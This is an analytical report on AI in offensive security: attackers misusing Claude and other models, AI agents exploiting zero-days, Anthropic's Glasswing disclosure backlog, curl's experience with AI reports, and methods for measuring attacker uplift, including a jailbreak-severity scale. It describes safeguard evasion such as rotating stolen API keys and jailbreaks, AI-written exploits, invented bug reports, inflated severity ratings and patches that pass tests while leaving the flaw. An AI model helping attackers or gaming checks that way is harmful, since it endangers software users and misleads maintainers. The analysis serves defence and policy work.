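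*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18, while the average for zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. If the larger figures include the zero-days, attacks on flaws that already had a patch more than doubled, from about three a month to about seven. Google's analysts attribute the overall rise to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days." They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to search for unknown flaws.

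Their explanation fits the laboratory results, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm it. Disclosures had doubled, so attackers also had more flaws to choose from, and the number of high-risk ones rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI had found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Nothing in Greig's account establishes that the attackers used AI.

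The number of zero-days attackers used also jumped to 22 in August. One month is weak evidence of a trend, because even yearly totals vary a lot. IT Pro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026) notes that Google's count fell from a record 100 in 2023 to 78 the next year. But if the monthly figure stays near 22, attackers will use more than 250 zero-days in a year, far above the normal range.

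VulnCheck's count of early attacks held steady while Google's rose, but both can be right. VulnCheck's list is much longer and includes many minor website plugins, which could hide a rise in attacks on more important products. The best models also improved during the summer, after the period VulnCheck covered.

### Which steps attackers use AI for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The company chose its most notable cases for the report, so they are probably more advanced than ordinary misuse.

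Even in these cases, attackers relied heavily on stolen access. A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, used AI to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In July, Microsoft had described part of the same operation, which targeted hotel guests. The group also used stolen credentials to enter a North African government agency and take more than 300,000 national identity records.

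Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, worked in a similar way. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In one break-in, the criminals went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

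Anthropic argues that AI's help across a whole attack is a greater risk than its ability to develop exploits, because attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer people. The cases support this, since attackers used AI mostly before and after they broke in. But Anthropic has no comparison with similar attackers who lacked AI, so it cannot say how much of their success was due to Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026), a law firm's digest, draws a different conclusion from Anthropic's first year of threat reports, that attackers use AI to make their attacks more technically advanced. In the September cases, however, AI more often replaced labour than made new kinds of attack possible.

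Other companies' reports also show attackers relying less on exploits than on stolen or weak logins. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* covers seven incidents involving AI agents and finds that the common way in was weak credentials and badly protected login systems. In one of the seven, the attacker exploited a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to extort money from the owners of databases. Tenable sells products that find this sort of exposure, so it has a reason to stress it, but its finding agrees with Anthropic's.

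The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) shows attackers handing exploit writing to AI as well, with a framework that turned patches into exploits without human help. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that the framework targeted popular web applications, ran the exploits it wrote, and used both leading commercial models and models on the attacker's own computers. Google found the framework on a server that also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear how much of the stolen data came from the AI-written exploits.

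Google says AI has changed the speed and scale of break-ins but that their mechanics "remain the same." Its analysts also describe many AI-written exploits that do not work, despite claims that they do. These waste defenders' time and may waste attackers' time too. An agent that can test its own exploit against a real target has an advantage because the test shows immediately whether the code works.

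### Attacks on flaws that nobody had reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely against a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication but still required a valid username and password. Google told the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began.

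Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. It is highly confident that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, but does not think the model was Gemini. The flaw was a logic error, which conventional tools for finding crashes are poorly suited to detect.

Anthropic's September report describes two more cases. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeting European political parties and media used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress. The exploit gave the activist control of at least four websites. Anthropic counts 42 targets in the campaign and says the activist broke into at least 14, so many of the break-ins must have involved other methods.

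In the other case, a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, used Claude to look for flaws around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also built working exploits for several families of network devices and tried to exploit the same kinds of devices at government organisations. Anthropic does not report whether the group got into any of these organisations through an unknown flaw. In some of its break-ins, the group used weak or stolen passwords and control panels left open to the internet.

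*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes the clearest case, which Amazon reported. An attacker whom Amazon links to China began an operation against universities in East Asia on 8 September 2026. The attacker gave AI agents a list of addresses and told them to gain control of a machine. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on one server without success. They also collected about 80 real usernames and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours, but none worked.

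The agents then found an unknown flaw in an open-source program that uses AI to analyse medical images. They went from studying the program to placing files of their choice on its server in about 11 minutes, and took full control of the machine in a later session. The human operator stepped in once, to direct them to a second university that ran the same software. Days earlier, according to CyberInsider, Google had seen no attackers carry out the complete process, from finding a zero-day to exploiting it, against real targets.

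| Case | What AI did | Did attackers use an unknown flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, from Google in May | Helped find and exploit a flaw | Planned, and Google may have prevented it |
| French-speaking activist, from Anthropic | Developed and debugged an exploit | Yes, on at least four websites |
| Changsha group, from Anthropic | Found flaws and built exploits | Tested in a laboratory; use on victims not reported |
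| Attack on universities, from Amazon | Found a flaw and exploited it | Yes |
| Automated patch framework, from Google in November | Turned patches into exploits and ran them | No, the flaws already had patches |

The Google, WordPress and Amazon cases all involve web software, and none resembles the V8 memory errors that dominate some laboratory tests. In the Amazon case, finding the flaw was clearly harder than exploiting it, since the agents had failed for most of a day before they found it. If a model had agreed to search the imaging program but refused to write the exploit, the attacker would have had little left to do. The WordPress case is less clear, because the activist asked Claude to debug the exploit, which suggests writing the exploit took some work.

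### What these reports miss

Amazon and Google both learned about automated attacks from servers that the attackers had left open to anyone on the internet, so their reports probably overrepresent careless attackers, and perhaps less skilled ones.

Each AI company also sees only what happens on its own service. The Changsha group tested exploits in its own laboratory, and Anthropic could follow the group's requests to Claude more easily than what happened on victims' machines. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI company sees the activity. The framework Google found used such local models alongside commercial ones, so each commercial provider would have seen only part of the operation.

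An exploit also carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it. Google recognised the May exploit as AI-built partly by its made-up score. If the criminals had tidied up the code, it might have been recorded as an ordinary zero-day. VulnCheck's list records that attackers used a flaw, but not whether AI helped them. The confirmed cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can use them to calculate the share of attacks that involve an AI-built exploit.

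Attackers also use stolen accounts to hide misuse. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen Claude keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched to using those keys for their own work. Another criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to reach it.

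Reports from AI and security companies can overstate the danger, because the companies choose dramatic cases and several of them sell protection against the attacks they describe. Garrity calls the danger of AI-assisted discovery "overhyped" on the evidence so far, but his data end in June, before the attacks that Amazon and Google reported in November.

### Where attackers get stuck

Most of the attackers in these reports did not need a new exploit to get in. A stolen password works even on a fully patched system, and phishing can collect thousands of passwords. Attackers who did exploit flaws often used old ones that the systems' owners had not patched. An AI model that refused to write exploits but helped with everything else would still give criminals like ShinyHunters most of what they gained from Claude.

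Exploits matter more when attackers cannot get in with passwords, as happened at the university in Amazon's case. They also matter to spies who want to enter one particular organisation and cannot move on to an easier victim. During a 2025 espionage campaign, hackers linked to China targeted software companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks they could use it to discover new flaws in those companies' products. If that was their aim, they needed more flaws as well as more exploits.

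Attackers may leave most published flaws alone because they already have enough ways in, or because most flaws have been too much trouble to exploit for what they offer. Easier exploitation would change little in the first case but lead to many more attacks in the second. VulnCheck's data up to June fit the first explanation better, because early attacks barely increased while the supply of flaws grew rapidly. Google's data up to August fit the second better, especially the rise in attacks on patched flaws.

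The second explanation will probably become more accurate as models improve. Anthropic points out that AI lowers the cost of an attack without much changing what the attacker can earn, so targets that weren't worth the effort become profitable. A small company with an unusual program used to have some protection because no criminal would spend a week on it, but an agent might need only a few minutes. A rule against writing exploits would help such a company most if its passwords were well protected and its patches were late, and much less if its employees' passwords were already for sale.

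## What happened when AI found flaws by the thousand

Anthropic and OpenAI treat finding a flaw as less risky than exploiting it. But finding a flaw protects people only if somebody fixes it, and in 2026 AI models began to find flaws much faster than people could check or fix them. The companies that ran the largest searches have published figures on what happened to the flaws they found. Their experience is a rough test of whether finding flaws without building exploits is safe and useful.

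### From candidate to repair

Project Glasswing began in April and gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco search their own products for flaws, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that no public count includes what they find and quietly patch. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and publishes running totals for those searches.

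The models first produce a list of candidates. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for everything. The table compares figures from May with the November count from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, except for the number of candidates, which comes from Techzine.

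| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers will reject some of these, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an outside check. Many are also recent, since more than half of all the reports reached maintainers after early September, judging by VulnCheck's count from that month.

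A larger backlog has built up before the reporting stage. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it and its partners lack the capacity. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had received no outside review and had not reached maintainers.

On 9 November, Patrick Garrity published a review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He used Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of the flaws the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. In two months it had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes, and Garrity called the overall result "a staggering failure". Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity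 Magazine's request for comment when the magazine published its article (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. Cornelißen found that only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about twice as many as the fixes it counts. It also sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be sceptical of a competing source. Still, 629 fixes from 5,087 reports is a low rate, so Garrity's main complaint holds even with the higher figure.

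Garrity also questions Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of its findings are valid, since the ledger lists about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The percentage covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. A real flaw counts as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The percentage is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the models invent flaws, but a poor guide to how many reports a maintainer will find useful.

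Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, according to VulnCheck. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, but a successful defensive programme would also keep the number low, because maintainers would fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. For each private finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that nobody can use to recover them. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic has not changed the details since it published the hash, but until the finding is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is real.

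### Google's and OpenAI's searches

Google started earlier and on a smaller scale. Its AI agent Big Sleep, which Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory error in the database program SQLite in autumn 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use. The next month, Google announced the agent's first 20 public findings. Big Sleep had found and reproduced each one without help, and a human expert had checked each report before Google sent it.

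Some recipients were unhappy even with reports of this quality. In late 2025, volunteers at FFmpeg, a free video software project, objected to a Big Sleep report about code for playing video from a 1995 computer game. They thought a company as rich as Google should send a fix with the report, or pay for one.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating-system kernel, each of which could let a user exceed their permissions. It said the model had also found three critical flaws in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with maintainers on these. It has not published a running count like Anthropic's, so outsiders cannot tell how many have a fix.

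All three companies report flaws privately first, but they have disagreed about deadlines. Google applied Project Zero's 90-day limit to Big Sleep. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, set no fixed deadline because the company expected AI to find more complicated flaws that would take longer to repair. Anthropic and Project Zero have since shortened their deadlines in response to the growing number of discoveries. An open-ended timeline gives overloaded maintainers more time, but it also removes the pressure that made vendors fix the bugs Project Zero reported.

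All of these programmes go beyond finding flaws. OpenAI grades its models on whether they find a severe flaw, build a working proof of concept and write a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two V8 flaws that together let an attacker escape the engine's sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed them and told Google, and OpenAI publicly explained the main one after Google fixed it. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) details the five attack chains that the company's unreleased model built in the laboratory. The companies evidently find exploits useful for defence, but they let few customers make them.

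### What maintainers need from a report

The best account of receiving these reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an early AI-written report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging tool's output was made up. Reports like this were written politely and confidently, and each one took time to disprove. On 1 February 2026 the curl project stopped paying bounties, which had given people a reason to submit anything that might earn money.

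The invented reports mostly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). During one stretch in October 2026, it received about ten a day, even though it no longer paid a bounty for them (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). Most of these described something real. Ending the bounty may have helped improve the quality, but AI models also improved a great deal that year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

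A better report can take longer to handle. Stenberg says each one takes hours or days of work to understand and judge, while the repair is usually quick. A reproducible proof of concept shortens that assessment because a maintainer can run it before studying the explanation, and an invented flaw cannot be reproduced.

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic went further, reporting a memory error to curl together with a complete, packaged demonstration that a hostile server could use it to run code on a user's machine. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) says that curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. He calls the report and the demonstration "awesome". The team rated the flaw high but not critical, because an attack would need many conditions to be met at once and would most likely only crash the program.

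If Anthropic had sent only the location of the error, the team would have had to work out whether it led to a crash or a takeover. The team might have rated the flaw lower and kept to its normal schedule. This is a strong reason not to limit an assistant to finding flaws. Somebody has to do the remaining analysis before a repair, and if the assistant can't, it falls to the maintainers, who have the least time for it.

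### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

A proof of concept does not answer every question about a reported flaw, as curl's maintainers found when the project joined OSS Scanner. Anthropic launched this free service in October to scan open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models found. With OSS Scanner, the projects' maintainers do more of the checking.

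On 5 November, curl received 45 findings at once, with reproducers and, in many cases, suggested patches. Anthropic's analysis had rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the curl team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Garrity's review quoted an unfinished count, in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 findings were not vulnerabilities. In the final count, only 11% of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities, but 41 identified a real problem. Anthropic's labels were therefore less accurate than the unfinished count suggested, though its models understood the code better. One finding was completely wrong because the model had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

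The reproducers could show that curl misbehaved, but not that the bug was a security risk. Stenberg says models often combine curl's options in sequences that no real application would use. To tell whether a bug is a vulnerability, a maintainer needs to know whether an attacker could trigger it in normal use and what the attacker would gain. For a memory error, finding out what the attacker would gain may require building an exploit primitive or a working exploit.

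Not every report needs an exploit. Most of curl's 45 findings deserved a shorter report and a lower severity label. An exploit is worth building when the finder believes the flaw is serious, because the maintainers then have to decide whether to drop other work. Severity labels alone are a weak basis for that decision. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

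The length of AI-written reports also burdens maintainers. Stenberg finds them far too long even when the problem is simple, and curl now tells reporters not to paste in "massive, AI-generated explanations". OpenAI's grading may encourage long reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol in the test of report writing, and OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The two models might rank differently if the test measured how quickly maintainers could act on a report.

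### A backlog of known flaws

Every confirmed but unfixed flaw is a risk, because someone could steal or leak the list, or attackers could find the same flaw independently. Garrity says he warned in September that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix them first. He thinks the jump in the ledger's duplicates, from two that month to about 1,650 in November, supports this. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so part of the jump may come from the timing of updates, and some duplicates may be flaws that its own models found twice.

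If rediscovery is common, there is less reason to leave flaws undiscovered or to keep them secret. The flaws were already in the code, and an attacker with a similar model could find them whether or not Anthropic had looked. A discovery programme is dangerous mainly because it collects many flaws in one place and because of how long they stay there. A company can limit both dangers by searching no faster than it can report flaws and maintainers can fix them. Techzine reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down in May, when a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

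curl has responded to its own backlog by giving up some secrecy. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help to judge and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers "a slightly longer window of opportunity" but sees no alternative, because the team is close to exhaustion. The flaws concerned are minor, and volunteers who burn out would leave the serious ones unfixed too. So the choice seems right, though users are paying for it with some of their safety.

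Publishing a patch creates its own risk because it points to the flaw it fixes. Stenberg says that when curl publishes fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" immediately has models look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the repairs. Attackers can do the same. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and the team then needed 55 separate patches to update three older versions (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026). Anyone who had not installed one of these updates was running a program with 24 publicly documented flaws.

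AI could in principle supply the missing repairs. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, and both models had a low success rate. The paper counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying error in place. Six hard cases don't show how well models fix ordinary bugs, and newer models have come out since. Stenberg's experience with curl was similar but milder. A few of Anthropic's patches were almost exactly what the project needed, but most of the repairs took human work.

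Exploits also help test patches. A patch that stops one crashing input may leave the flaw exploitable in another way, so someone has to try other attacks. An assistant that writes patches but refuses to attack them leaves that testing to people.

Some projects may soon have nobody to handle reports of flaws. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts connections, will stop work on it in April 2027, and curl plans to drop support for it. Stenberg does not say that AI reports led the maintainers to stop. After they do, a scanner could still find flaws in the library, but there would be no maintainers to read the reports, and devices around the world would still be using the code.

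### Weaknesses with no quick repair

A maintainer can fix a program that handles encryption badly, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to deal with, because every program that implements the method correctly has it. The only remedy is to replace the method everywhere, including in devices that rarely receive updates.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses of this kind in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected methods. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and will not publish how they found them. They advise moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set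 of newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December that are hard to reconcile. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if only a government could afford the attacks, but outsiders have no way to check.

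The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The joint statement does not announce a pause. It defends the testing as a way to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. It also says both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

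Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, published an essay in Fortune that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If honest researchers stop trying, the remaining attempts will come from people who keep their results to themselves.

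Her argument depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could. But it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones, and both companies have models that few others can match. If foreign laboratories are a year or more behind, a pause might delay the attacks as well as the warning. But a pause would not fix the weaknesses already found, and replacing the affected methods will take years, so an early warning is very useful even if rivals are somewhat behind.

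The NSA's role is awkward because it protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones, and it could use an unpublished weakness to do so. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief objects that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Companies and governments elsewhere must replace their encryption without knowing which parts are weak. Publishing the details now would be worse, since attackers could act on them long before most systems had changed. Naming only the affected methods would help people decide what to replace first, but it would also tell capable attackers where to look.

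After finding a software flaw, an attacker still has work to do, at least in the harder cases, and a patch can arrive before the attacker finishes. With these cryptographic weaknesses, no patch is coming, and the mathematical result may be most of the attack. An adversary who has recorded encrypted messages can decrypt them later, even if the sender has since changed to a safer method. A rule that let a model find such a weakness but not write the attack program would therefore withhold the less important part of the attack.

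Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore set their restriction at an earlier stage for cryptography, where it covers developing any attack, but only on methods in wide use. The wording allows a student to ask a model to look for weaknesses in a newly proposed method, which cryptographers need people to do before anyone relies on the method.

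## How to measure attacker uplift

Every restriction on an AI model hinders defenders in some way. For example, a maintainer who can't get an exploit may underestimate a serious flaw. A restriction is justified only if it also keeps attackers from getting something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Few published tests measure whether it does, because most record only what a model can do.

### What to subtract from what

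Attacker uplift is the difference between two rates of success:

*uplift = success with the model under a given policy − success with the best alternative*

Both rates must refer to the same attacker, target, budget and time limit. The policy is the set of rules and safeguards that the attacker faces. The best alternative could be a rival model, a free hacking tool, a purchased exploit, or a combination of these.

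Suppose a criminal has $5,000 and a week to break into a company's file server. With free tools and an older model, he succeeds 30% of the time. With a new model, he succeeds 35% of the time if its safeguards hold and 70% if he bypasses them. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points with safeguards and 40 without. An expert who already breaks in 70% of the time may gain nothing in either case.

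A benchmark score of 70% for the new model on this kind of task would not by itself reveal any of these differences. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools around it. This is a sensible way to estimate the most attackers could get out of a model, but it does not show what an ordinary user gets, or how much of that was already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

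*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a measure close to the definition above. A developer first estimates the risk without its AI assistant, from how long an attack takes and how many people would spend that long on one. It then estimates the risk with an unprotected assistant and tests the safeguards to estimate how much they reduce it. The result is the remaining risk minus the risk without the assistant. The weakest part of the method is estimating how many people would spend a given amount of time on an attack, because developers can't get reliable answers by surveying criminals.

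### A baseline that moves

The best alternative improves over time, so a model's uplift can shrink while the model stays the same. Anthropic built this into the draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it published in July 2026. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it rates |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on |
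| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to find and use.

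Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. In two examples, a jailbreak lets a model find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. In a third, a model finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in all three, but the third gets level 0 "because the baseline moved."

The example is simple because every part of a Log4Shell attack is now public. Many other old flaws have a public description but no public exploit. A jailbreak that helped someone find such a flaw would add nothing, but one that produced the exploit might add a lot. A developer using the scale would therefore need to rate the capability gain separately for each step.

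Anthropic had applied similar reasoning in June, when it gave eight other models the tasks that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. All eight could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could also find the same flaws. On those tasks, Fable 5 gave attackers little or no uplift over models they could already use.

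This check is better evidence than a benchmark score because it also tests alternative models. But Anthropic ran it while trying to get the government's export order lifted, and didn't report the number of attempts or the instructions given to the other models. Those instructions matter because the task is much easier if a model is told which file to examine. The check also covers only what the Amazon researchers produced, so it can't rule out that the same technique would have worked on something harder.

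### Why limits can drift upward

A developer that compares its model only with its rivals' models can nearly always conclude that its own adds little. Suppose each company may release a model that raises attackers' success by up to 5 points over the best model already available. After eight such releases, success could be 40 points higher, even though every company stayed within the limit.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. Its main concern is open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers have no shared baseline. It compares their approach to a European transport rule that requires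 a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That standard is more reassuring for railways, whose existing level of safety rests on years of operation, than for AI, where the baseline may be a model that a rival released last month.

Both OpenAI and Google leave room for this drift. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts the availability of similar, poorly protected models as a reason to think that a release adds little risk, without setting those conditions. OpenAI's conditions help, but a company can meet the last one with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the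 least careful developer.

The objection is a good reason to add a fixed baseline while keeping the moving one. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, shows how much all AI models combined have helped attackers, which a government needs to know when it sets rules for the whole industry. The moving baseline, which is the tools available now, shows what one company would achieve by withholding one model. If every rival already offers the same help, withholding it protects nobody, even if AI as a whole has made attacks much easier.

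### A comparison from the Firefox test

Anthropic's test on 18 Firefox patches can show how much each restriction would reduce what an attacker could achieve. With safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview produced 14 crashes and 8 exploits, and Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits. Suppose Opus 4.8 is the attacker's best alternative, and Mythos Preview's developer can block its use for producing crashes, exploits, or both.

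The calculation depends on which model produced the crashing inputs that Opus 4.8 received for the exploit stage. Xiao and colleagues started each exploit attempt with a proof of concept from their earlier experiment, but they don't say explicitly whether the same model had produced it. They add each model's own crash time to its exploit time, which suggests that each model started from its own crashes, and the table relies on that assumption.

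| What the developer withholds | Who makes the crash | Who builds the exploit | Exploits from 18 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 8 |
| The crash step | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | About 6 (estimate) |
| The exploit step | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | 2 or 3 (estimate) |
| Both steps | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 2 |

The estimates apply each model's exploitation rate to the other model's crashes. Opus 4.8 exploited 2 of its 11 crashes, so at the same rate it would exploit about 2.5 of Mythos Preview's 14. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of its 14, so it would exploit about 6.3 of Opus 4.8's 11. The crashes that only Mythos Preview could produce are probably harder to exploit, so the 2.5 may be slightly high and the 6.3 slightly low.

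If Opus 4.8 started from Mythos Preview's crashes, its 2 exploits are the measured result of withholding only the exploit step, and withholding both steps would leave 2 or fewer. On either reading, withholding the exploit step removes most of Mythos Preview's advantage, and withholding the crash step as well removes little more. By the definition of uplift, full access to Mythos Preview adds 6 exploits in 18, or 33 percentage points. Withholding the exploit step reduces the uplift to about 3 percentage points.

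Safeguards sometimes fail, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. If an attacker got past them for one flaw in ten, the expected number of exploits would rise from about 2.5 to about 3. The baseline is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues switched off Opus 4.8's safeguards, which a real attacker would have to get past. But they tested only Claude models, and another company's model might have built more than 2 exploits. The table covers only 18 flaws, all in a JavaScript engine separated from the rest of the browser, so it is weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect than for which restriction matters more.

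The comparison doesn't cover unknown flaws, because each model received the patch, which shows where the flaw is. To exploit a zero-day, an attacker has to find it first. If only the stronger model could find a certain flaw, withholding that model's help with the search would reduce the attacker's success to zero, however good the weaker model was at writing exploits. For a flaw like Log4Shell, which takes almost no extra work to exploit once found, help with the search may be the only help worth withholding.

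A strong open-weight model would change the table more than any new safeguard. If someone released one as good as Mythos Preview, an attacker could get 8 exploits whatever the developer withheld. The uplift would then be zero, but maintainers who relied on the developer's model would still lose its help. If the open-weight model could build only 5 exploits, the uplift would be 3. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn after release, so this loss of benefit from withholding would be permanent.

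### Trials with people

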